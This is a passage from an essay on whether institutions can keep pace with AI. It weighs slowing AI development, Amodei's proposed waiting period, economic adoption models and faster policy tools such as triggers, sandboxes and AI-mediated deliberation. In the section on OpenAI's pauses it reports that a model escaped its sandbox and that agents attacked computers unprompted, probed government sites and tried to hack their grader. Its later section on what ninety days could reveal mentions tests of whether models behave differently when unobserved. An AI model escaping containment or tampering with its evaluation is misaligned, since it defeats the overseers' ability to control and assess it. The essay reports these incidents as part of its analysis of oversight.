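A claim so far outside ordinary experience needs strong evidence, and Thorstad argues that its defenders have supplied too little. Good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. When a process has several necessary parts, the slowest part limits the whole, so speeding up the others soon stops helping. Hardware also faces physical limits. Finally, performance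 often grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. For decades the computing power available to chess programs grew exponentially, while their ratings rose roughly in a straight line.

Three of these points, on the difficulty of finding ideas, the limits of hardware and the slow returns to computing power, concern only AI capability, and they are less decisive than they look. MacAskill and Moorhouse already assume in their growth model that ideas become much harder to find, and they still get a century of progress in a decade. In chess, linear progress took programs from losing to amateurs to beating the world champion.

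Thorstad demands strong evidence for forecasts of vast superintelligence, but a much weaker claim would be enough to worry a reformer. AI could upset the labor market within a few years without being orders of magnitude more intelligent than anyone. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies most broadly, since a court case or a building permit can delay social change just as a slow experiment delays research. On this point his argument supports Narayanan and Kapoor's. Otherwise the two positions are largely independent. Even if Thorstad is right, people could adopt existing AI very quickly, and hospitals and courts could still take decades to change if he is wrong.

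### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

The 2025 essay said little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It predicted that AI research would gradually become more automated and said that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's impact on society. The guide published that September conceded in a footnote that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

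By July 2026 this reservation had become part of the thesis. Narayanan told the conference that the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He also split diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, in which people reorganize their work. He expects adaptation to take decades and thinks it has barely started, even in software engineering. He now thinks some form of recursive self-improvement can be achieved in a laboratory, but denies that it would automatically lead to superintelligence or mass unemployment. A better model does not remove the need for clinical trials, for example, which often involve thousands of patients and take ten to fifteen years.

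Their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), goes further toward reform. It announced a research organization to study what holds back AI's effects on society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organizational change to set the pace of those effects. They now say that institutions need serious reform to go on serving their purpose, and that slowing change can provide valuable time. They object to slowing it only when keeping things as they are becomes a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

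The new program conflicts to some degree with the old reassurance that society will change slowly, because the bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits also give reformers time. For example, Kapoor and his colleagues want to know whether drug testing could be faster, perhaps by replacing some of it with computer simulation. Faster testing would benefit patients, but medicine would also change faster, and regulators would have less time to learn from each new class of drugs.

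### Fast changes within a slow average

If ninety-nine parts of society take thirty years to change and one takes six months, the average is still almost thirty years. That average offers little reassurance if the exception is the army. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection, arguing that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but that this does not show AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

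Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their 2025 analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures. This is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it leaves a large gap in an argument that free societies will have time to correct their mistakes. Only one military would have to adopt the automated army that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, and a military has a single chain of command and, in wartime, strong reasons to skip the cautious trials that slow adoption in hospitals.

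Cyberattacks are a second exception. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. He accepts that it will affect jobs slowly but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker does not have to wait for any organization to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

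Kapoor and Narayanan cite the history of automated tools that search software for flaws. These tools have outperformed unaided human experts for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a bad period, when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that AI may cause another. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They point out that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances.

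This is a good reply for harms people can recover from. After a cyberattack, a city can restore its computers from backups and patch the flaw, and it will be better protected next time. The reply is less persuasive for an engineered pandemic, where the first failure could kill millions of people. It also depends on governments building resilience in time. Kapoor and Narayanan blame "sclerosis in the federal government" for the temptation to use emergency powers, and they say American policy on resilience has been underwhelming so far.

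The third exception is research inside a leading AI laboratory, where the researchers who build a new model can start using it the same day. Clinical trials and hesitant customers delay AI's adoption in the rest of the economy, but researchers don't have to wait for either before using one model to help develop the next.

Narayanan answers that AI remains much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones, and that research needs judgment and creativity. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when given open-ended research problems. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly, because their results cover only the systems they tested and AI improves quickly. Narayanan also argues that a laboratory success would give AI little power until people chose to deploy it, and that people can refuse, for example,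 to give it control of companies. This is true of a technology that needs millions of willing users, but a single government could decide for everyone, and so could the laboratory if it found a use for the model that needed nobody else's consent.

### What would count against the view

Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is partly hard to test by that standard. They say that a breakthrough in AI capability should not count against it, nor a disappointing model in its favor, and that it will seem almost tautological to people who share it. However, they do name the adoption rate of new applications as a key metric.

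The clearest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be rapid adoption in work where mistakes do serious harm. If courts, hospitals or banks began handing important decisions to new AI systems within months of their release, safety concerns would be limiting adoption less than Narayanan and Kapoor believe. The number of people with an AI account is weak evidence of this kind of adoption, and it would be much more useful to measure hours of use, what kinds of decisions the systems make, and whether anyone checks the results.

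Evidence against this view would also include many established firms redesigning their work around AI in two or three years, since on this view adaptation takes decades. It would also count against the view if AI agents regularly produced open-ended research good enough for expert reviewers, especially if progress outside the laboratory then sped up. On misuse, the evidence against it would be attackers keeping a lasting advantage even after defenders had the same tools.

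A government can measure how long each new capability takes to change ordinary practice in a particular field and compare that with its own response time, rather than waiting thirty years to find out whether adaptation takes that long.

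## The view that AI should be slowed so that reform can keep pace

A government that responds too slowly to a technology can try to act faster or to slow the technology down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree while an army is already cutting down his forest. By September Amodei was arguing that AI companies must slow down.

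### Spacing the steps

In the unemployment insurance example, if thirty years of change happen in three, officials have time for only one three-year round of trial and correction. If slowing AI could spread the same changes over fifteen years, they would get five rounds without having to work faster. Slowing AI also wouldn't require a design for the future society. It would protect the procedure by which people find out what they want to keep, which makes it easier to reconcile with Popper than most large policies are.

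The gaps between changes matter as well as the average pace. Suppose AI takes over bookkeeping in January, legal drafting in March and warehouse work in May, and then little else changes for two years. The average pace is modest, but officials who see unemployment rise that summer can't tell which change caused it. If the same three changes came ten months apart, officials could learn a good deal about the first before the second arrived. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, suggest that AI may bring a series of transformative changes to society rather than one great step. If so, slowing AI could lengthen the gaps between those changes.

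The mathematician John von Neumann came close to this argument in his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", which Nielsen (2024) quotes at length in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* Von Neumann blamed the dangers of his time on the speed of progress, and thought the only remaining safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He asked whether people could make the necessary adjustments fast enough. But he thought there was no cure for progress, and instead of concluding that it should be slowed, he hoped that patience, flexibility and intelligence would be enough.

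The case for slowing AI to protect Popper's method is an inference from Popper's premises. The main advocates of slowing in 2026 reached that policy through a different argument. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argue from safety alone, because they fear that people will lose control of AI systems much more capable than humans. Amodei also argues mainly from safety, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he adds that society must have a say in how people use AI and that more time for public deliberation would be good. That is an open-society reason, though he offers it as a further benefit.

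The argument for slowing AI so that reform can keep pace differs from the argument based on loss of control because it could still apply if AI systems were safe. If researchers proved that every AI system would do exactly what its owner asked, someone worried only about loss of control could stop asking for delay. A follower of Popper might still want the extra time, because obedient systems could replace office workers and disrupt schools faster than anyone could learn how to respond.

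### The letter, the pauses and the waiting period

The first large proposal of 2026 was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28 by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. The first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the leading companies (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They explained that society may need the option to buy time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations that would make a slowdown possible,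 and left open when to use them.

OpenAI then paused twice on its own. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on August 18, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where developers run models they do not yet trust. Axios described it as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited as concerns both early evidence that its next model might cross the company's highest threshold for hacking ability and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

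OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains its leading models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is error correction on a small scale, in which engineers found a fault, stopped, changed the setup and resumed. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes someone to notice a problem and decide to give the order.

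On November 30, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a five-part law for the leading AI companies: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a general means of pacing progress. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

The proposed speed limit, which Häggström (2026) quotes in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is a waiting period. A company that trains a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During the wait, its staff may still use the new model for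 safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A waiting period ends on a set date whether or not anyone has learned anything, but Amodei's fifth principle would block the training or use of a model that passes a capability threshold until its safeguards have improved to match. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Like Amodei, OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the statement also titled *People must remain in control of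 the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The complaint has some merit, since Parekh notes that OpenAI named no government role and no means of enforcement.

In principle, a condition suits piecemeal reform better than a date does. The designers of the unemployment fund wrote down what they expected before the scheme began. A good threshold would require a company to do the same and to name the test in advance, and someone outside the company would have to judge the result. But the science of such tests is young. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects contested judgment calls whenever a government blocks a model, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is cruder, but officials could apply it without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

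### What ninety days could reveal

Much computer security work can be done in three months. When Anthropic delayed its next model, it moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, many of them found by its own models. Testers could also use a waiting period to check whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, or whether it tries to tamper with its own evaluation, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. They can run such a test thousands of times in a week, and if the test is faulty, they can fix it and run it again before the period ends.

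Effects on employment take longer to appear. A worker who lost a job to the new model on its first day would, on day 90, be only halfway through the imaginary fund's twenty-six weeks of benefits. Many firms would not yet have decided whether to replace the people who left. A school would have taught about one term, and it may take years to find out whether children who write with AI learn to write without it. Most voters would not have had an election. Even a careful legislature would know little more about these effects on day 90 than on day one.

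Repeating the wait for every new model would add only a few months of delay, according to a forecasting model used by Lifland and his colleagues. They generously assumed that a 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every improvement, however small. Their median estimate is a delay of about two months for the full automation of AI research, and three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. They stress that both numbers are very uncertain. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's postponement of its training run would add two or three days of delay, which they suspect is a slight underestimate.

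Five months is less than a seventh of the time the officials who run the unemployment fund need for one round. To complete three rounds instead of one, they would need the changes that would have taken three years to take nine. The waiting period would provide five months of those six extra years.

It also falls well short of the slowdown Amodei hopes for. In September he wrote that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Häggström multiplies Anthropic's 14 days by six generations of models and gets 84 days. He compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and easing off the accelerator when the only sensible thing is to stop. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use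 the time to seek an international agreement. A slowdown of many years would help people who reform pensions or schools far more than Amodei's wait would, though that is not Häggström's or Lifland's aim.

The waiting period still has a purpose, which is to keep a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Lifland considers it promising and thinks it would be good for companies to practice it. The wait gives a leading laboratory time to examine what it has built, but it does not give the rest of society time to adapt.

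### Who would do the observing

People will learn from a delay only if someone uses it to look for problems. AI companies now do much of that work themselves, and they have reasons not to find too many. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the AI race when he proposed to slow it.

Amodei's answer is to give outsiders inside access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, roughly the access of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. METR's staff can look at how Anthropic trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments, without waiting for a finished product or relying on the company's own summary. Anthropic cannot veto what they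 publish, though it can require narrow redactions.

The arrangement has already produced bad news for the company. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research, and that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Popper's benevolent dictator would have missed this kind of correction. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. The public would have more reason to trust it if a regulator or a second group of evaluators could read the evidence and publicly confirm that it supports what METR wrote.

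An examiner inside an AI company can see only what happens there. According to Parekh, the outside tests in Amodei's proposed law cover biological and cyber risks, loss of control and national security. Six people at Anthropic, however good, won't hear from a translator who can no longer find work or a teacher whose pupils have stopped reading. In the insurance example, the officials learned about casual workers from the dockers' union and the newspapers. If the purpose of slowing is to let society learn, labor statisticians, school inspectors, courts and unions need the extra time at least as much as METR does, and they need funding to use it.

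### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

In "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model when it is better to adopt a new technology slowly. Their economy has many sectors, such as farming, banking and medicine, and each can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that is more productive and improves faster. The new technology may also do serious harm through misuse, and at the start nobody knows whether it will. If the harm emerges, some of the sectors that have adopted the new technology will be unable to go back to the old one.

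In this model, people learn more about whether the technology is dangerous as time passes. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 50% chance of causing a disaster in any year. After three years without a disaster, the probability that it is dangerous has fallen to about 3%. A planner who wants the best outcome for society therefore lets sectors adopt the technology gradually, and more quickly as confidence in its safety grows. It makes sense to start where the possible damage is small compared with the gain, perhaps with bookkeeping, and to leave power grids until later.

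Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gain, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Society has more to lose if it is stuck with a powerful technology that proves harmful, so it is worth giving up more of the early gains to learn about the harm first. Without regulation, firms that do not pay for all the harm they cause will adopt the technology too early. A single tax or rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough, because risks differ between sectors.

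The case for slowing AI depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that some adoption is irreversible, and the second is that knowledge about the danger grows with time, however few people use the technology. The first is plausible for much of AI, since a bank that has dismissed its loan officers and let its old procedures lapse can't easily bring them back. The second is harder to accept. Laboratory research does continue during a delay, but people learned how social media affected teenagers only after it was in use outside the laboratory.

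### Gans's case for learning through use

The economist Joshua Gans changes the second assumption in "How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption" (2024), which is partly a response to proposals to delay AI until people understand its harms. In his analysis, regulators may learn about a harm only by watching people use the technology. If so, delay postpones the discovery along with the harm, and the best policy is generally to adopt AI faster so that problems surface sooner and regulators can react. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can stop using the technology once they find a problem.

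An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Hospitals can adopt an AI tool that is worth 1 unit a year to the country for ten years, but there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw. If it is flawed and every hospital has adopted it, the country loses 20 units if hospitals cannot return to their old methods and 2 units if they can. The government can approve the tool everywhere now, wait a year, or try it in 5% of hospitals for a year. The example assumes that this trial would reveal the flaw. The table gives the average result of each policy.

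| Policy | Cannot go back; flaw becomes known with time | Cannot go back; flaw becomes known only through use | Can go back; flaw becomes known only through use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 7.2 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Try in 5% of hospitals first | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 |

In the first column, waiting is best, as Acemoglu and Lensman would expect, because the government gives up one unit of benefit but never adopts a flawed tool. In the second column, waiting is the worst choice, because the government loses a year's benefit and learns nothing. In the third column, it is best to adopt the tool at once and observe the results, because hospitals can easily undo the mistake. This is Gans's result in its strongest form.

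The small trial never does much worse than the best alternative, and it is clearly the best option in the middle column, where flaws can be found only through use and mistakes are permanent. Popper recommended something close to this. However, it depends on the flaw showing up in a small trial. A tool that misreads X-rays will misread them in a few hospitals too. A tool that lets hospitals train fewer young doctors may look harmless when 5% of hospitals adopt it, because they can still hire doctors trained elsewhere, but cause a shortage when all of them do. Many of AI's effects on work and politics are probably like this shortage and will appear only when adoption is wide. For those, a government can at least widen the trial in stages and leave enough time between them to notice trouble.

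Some supporters of rapid development go further than Gans. They hold that fast progress is the best way to correct errors, because better AI will find and repair the faults of earlier systems.

### Slowing the next model or slowing the use of this one

Both economic models concern the adoption of a technology, while Amodei's waiting period concerns the development of the next one. This difference considerably weakens Gans's objection. A company can keep a new model out of AI research for 90 days and still let customers use it, so people will go on learning from ordinary use, which a ban on releasing the model would prevent. They may learn more, since the model they are studying will remain the leading one for longer.

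Anthropic has done some of each. According to Parekh, it has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. The pause sacrifices some learning, but it is easier to defend for harms that nobody could undo, such as help with a biological weapon, because no sensible government wants to discover them through use. Restricted release is a middle option. Fortune reports that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model in 2026 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials found capabilities similar to those that had earlier led them to restrict Anthropic's models. Such limited access resembles the 5% trial, provided that somebody records what the first users experience.

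Society would keep changing even if the development of new models stopped completely. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years. People would keep finding uses for existing models, and reformers would still have to respond, but to something more familiar. A school inspector who spent three years watching the same generation of AI tutors would know much more about them than one who saw six generations in that time.

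That knowledge might not carry over to the seventh generation. Amodei thinks the pause some people demanded in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Popper similarly thought that engineers can learn only so much from earlier machines. During a long halt at the wrong moment, people may learn a great deal about a system that will soon be irrelevant. This favors several shorter delays over a single long one, provided each follows a large advance and lasts long enough for the effects in question to appear.

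A delay of 90 days may be enough for security flaws, but it is too short for schools, and no delay would be enough without something to observe. An education ministry that wanted to know whether AI tutors harm children's reading could let a tenth of its districts use them for two years, keep the software as unchanged as possible, and compare the results with those of the other districts. If it instead banned the tutors everywhere for two years, it would protect children from any harm during that time but then face the same decision knowing little more than before. The ban would still be worth having if the ministry used the two years to hire inspectors and design the trial.

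## The view that institutions can be made fast enough

Reformers can also get more rounds of trial and correction by shortening each round. Suppose the three-year round in the unemployment insurance example consists of twelve months collecting figures and complaints, eighteen months investigating the problem and passing an amendment, and six months changing forms and payroll systems. Monthly data could cut the first stage to eight months. If Parliament had authorized the ministry in advance to adjust contribution rates within set limits, the second stage might take three months, and better software could cut the third to one. A round would then take a year, so three years of very rapid change would allow three rounds.

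The case for speeding up institutions is strong because much of their delay is waiting. An amendment has to wait for the annual report, then for a place in the legislative calendar, then for the next budget, and nobody learns anything in the meantime. AI can also do part of the remaining work, so institutions could get better at responding as the technology they are responding to improves. But officials would still have to wait out the twenty-six weeks of benefits, so they could complete at most six rounds in three years even if everything else were instant.

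### Deciding in advance

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a framework to help ministries, courts and regulators respond faster. Officials would track what AI systems can do and classify each use partly by how easily people can reverse its errors. They would review the rules every three or six months and write "if-then" triggers that automatically tighten controls or suspend a system after a certain pattern of incidents. Nobody has yet tested the framework, but governments have used most of its parts separately.

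Automatic triggers let governments respond faster because legislators settle the rule in advance, and it can then take effect in a downturn without a new vote. A 1970 law extends American unemployment benefits by up to thirteen weeks when the share of insured workers claiming them in a state reaches a set level, which Congress raised from 4% to 5% in 1981. The share must also be at least a fifth higher than in the same season of the previous two years. After the 2008 recession, however, unemployment stayed high for so long that the share was no longer a fifth higher than in the earlier years, and states were about to lose the extension. In December 2010 Congress let them compare with three earlier years instead of two. AI could defeat the trigger in another way if firms stopped hiring young people but laid off nobody, because few of the young people could claim benefits and the share would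 hardly rise.

Legislatures can remove failed rules faster if the rules expire unless renewed, because supporters then need a majority to keep a rule, instead of opponents needing one to repeal it. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 limited most of its powers to two years and required a vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary ones. Renewal can become a formality, though. In 2001 the US Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire after four years, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. An expiry date helps people learn only if somebody has measured what the rule did. If hundreds of AI rules expired every year, legislators would have little time to examine any of them.

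Regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules, help regulators notice faults before they harm many people. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 in which firms test new financial products on a limited number of real customers, usually for up to six months. Like the trial in 5% of hospitals, a sandbox can miss harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses a product.

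Continuous monitoring also shortens the time it takes to notice a policy's effects. When the US government sent most adults $600 in the winter of 2020–21, economists at Opportunity Insights, a research group at Harvard, used card-payment records to estimate within a month that households earning more than about $78,000 had spent very little of it. Official surveys would have taken much longer. Congress lowered the income limits before sending the next payments in March, although the estimate was only one of several reasons.

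More frequent measurement produces more false alarms. If an indicator has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is checked, officials who check it annually will get one about every twenty years, while those who check it weekly will get two or three a year. They can wait for stronger evidence before acting, but that uses up some of the time that monitoring saved.

### AI in drafting and public deliberation

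In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to write and amend laws, and expected it to make lawmaking 70% faster. AI can probably do much of this work, such as finding every existing law that a new one would contradict. But the Emirates have little free press and no elected legislature that can reject a law. Like Popper's benevolent dictator, their government has trouble hearing about its mistakes, even though it could correct them very quickly.

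Finding out what people want and which compromises they would accept is the slower task in an open society. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how Americans reformed the allocation of donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates commented on successive drafts, and the result was widely praised, but by the paper's account the process took twenty years.

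An experiment suggested that AI could help. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to sixteen. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and showed the group the winning statement. Members then criticized the statement, and the system revised it.

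To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited seventy-five groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator. The mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for popular statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. Groups that used the machine also ended up less divided, while groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not. The margin is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The machine had a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds for a task that took people several minutes.

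But those minutes were a small part of the process. Discussing one question took about 15 minutes, most of which participants spent reading, writing and voting. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, points out that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions but leave participants with as much to read and write as before. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) supports using AI in deliberation but argues that compressing the work of understanding other views would lose the changes of mind that make deliberation valuable.

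The larger savings are in preparation. Stanford University's online deliberation platform manages the speaking queue and agenda automatically, so organizers don't have to train moderators or book travel and a venue. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. In a Finnish trial, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one, and opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A government with such a platform could consult a citizens' panel on a narrow question in a two-hour session, instead of saving up questions for an expensive weekend meeting.

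AI may also improve discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a disputed policy in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups had better discussions than the video groups, by about a third of a standard deviation, with more developed arguments and more respect for objections. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed. The experiment measured the quality of discussion, and it is still unknown whether such groups also choose better policies.

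A faster consultation can still lose the most useful complaint. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that AI summaries underrepresent minority views. If ten thousand people commented on the unemployment fund and forty of them were dockers, a summary might leave out the dockers' problem, even if no official statistic had revealed it. AI systems can avoid this. The Habermas Machine gave minorities slightly more than their proportional weight after members criticized the first draft. But *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the objection that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which applies even to a fair system. Reformers who follow Popper need to know who still disagrees and why, so they should ask for the unresolved objections along with the agreed statement.

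### Simulated trials as a substitute for experience

Popper held that large-scale planning works only where many earlier trials have supplied detailed experience. If AI could simulate people accurately, a government might run a thousand simulated trials of a new pension law over a weekend and gain decades' worth of experience.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most serious attempts to simulate real people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then answered survey questions as each of them would. In a revised version of the study, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and added survey answers to the interviews, the simulations matched people's answers 72.8% of the time. People gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, and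 always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3% of the time.

That is impressive for attitudes, but reformers mainly need to know what people will do when a rule changes. In games played for real money, the detailed simulations predicted choices no better than the group average did. In five psychology experiments, they ranked the effects by size almost correctly but typically exaggerated them about fivefold. If forecasts for a higher contribution rate had the same error, a predicted 10% cut in layoffs would turn out to be 2%.

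Other tests have been less favorable. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulations of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the simulations with the same people in nineteen new studies. The correlation between people's responses and their simulations' responses averaged only 0.20, and the simulations were no more accurate than ones based on fourteen demographic facts such as age and income.

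A simulation can also look realistic and still get the effect of a policy wrong. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw messages about climate change. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as those from simple statistical models fitted to the human data, but their errors about the messages' effects were twice as large. The simulations were worst at predicting action, because real people's beliefs about the climate poorly predicted whether they would act, while simulated people's beliefs and actions were much more consistent. Li and Ji used small, older models, so the size of the errors may be out of date. Even so, a ministry that checks only whether simulated citizens sound like real ones has not tested whether the simulation can predict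 a policy's effects.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) identifies a further problem in several families of models. Changing the policy in a simulated trial can also change the kind of person the model simulates. If the prompt says that a worker receives double benefits, for example, the model may simulate someone poorer or longer out of work. The trial then partly compares different kinds of people, whereas a real trial gives the old and new policies to the same kinds of people.

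Better models may fix many of these faults, but they can't supply data about conditions that nobody has experienced. Language models learned about work from people who mostly needed jobs to live. To check a simulation of a country where half the jobs have disappeared, officials would need to observe people in such a country, and by then they could learn from the real experience instead. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common shortcut: researchers confirm that a simulation matches people in one setting, then rely on it in a related setting without human data. Even the initial match can be misleading. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) examines tests that pass a simulation if its effect is within a set margin of the human one. If the true human effect is smaller than that margin, a simulation that always predicts no effect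 can pass.

Simulations therefore can't provide the experience Popper required for large-scale change, but they can find mistakes. Suppose officials told a thousand AI agents to run imaginary factories and make as much money as possible under the draft insurance law. Some would probably discover that they could send workers home in every slack month at the fund's expense. Officials could confirm the loophole by reading the law, without trusting that the agents behave like real owners. The agents' tendency to act more selfishly and rationally than people, which Park and colleagues count as a distortion, would help here. Officials would notice the fault before the law took effect and could fix it before it harmed anyone. If the agents found nothing, however, officials would have learned little about how real people will respond.

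### AI as an evaluator of policy

AI can also help judge reforms that governments have already tried. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four language models on forty policies whose effects economists had already measured. GPT-5.2 gave the right answer 96.3% of the time, and the other three scored between 68% and 80%. One of the hardest cases involved day-care centers that fined parents for arriving late. Parents arrived late more often, apparently because they began to treat the fine as a price. Across all four models, only 39% of answers to this case were correct.

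Reformers most need an evaluator to catch surprising results like that one. GPT-5.2 did well even on the surprising cases, and newer models may do better. But all forty findings were published and prominent enough that the models had probably seen them in training, so a high score doesn't show that a model could work out the effect of a new policy. AI evaluation is more reliable when the system has fresh data from a real trial and people can check its calculations. It then shortens the months-long wait between collecting the data and understanding them.

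### Defensive accelerationism

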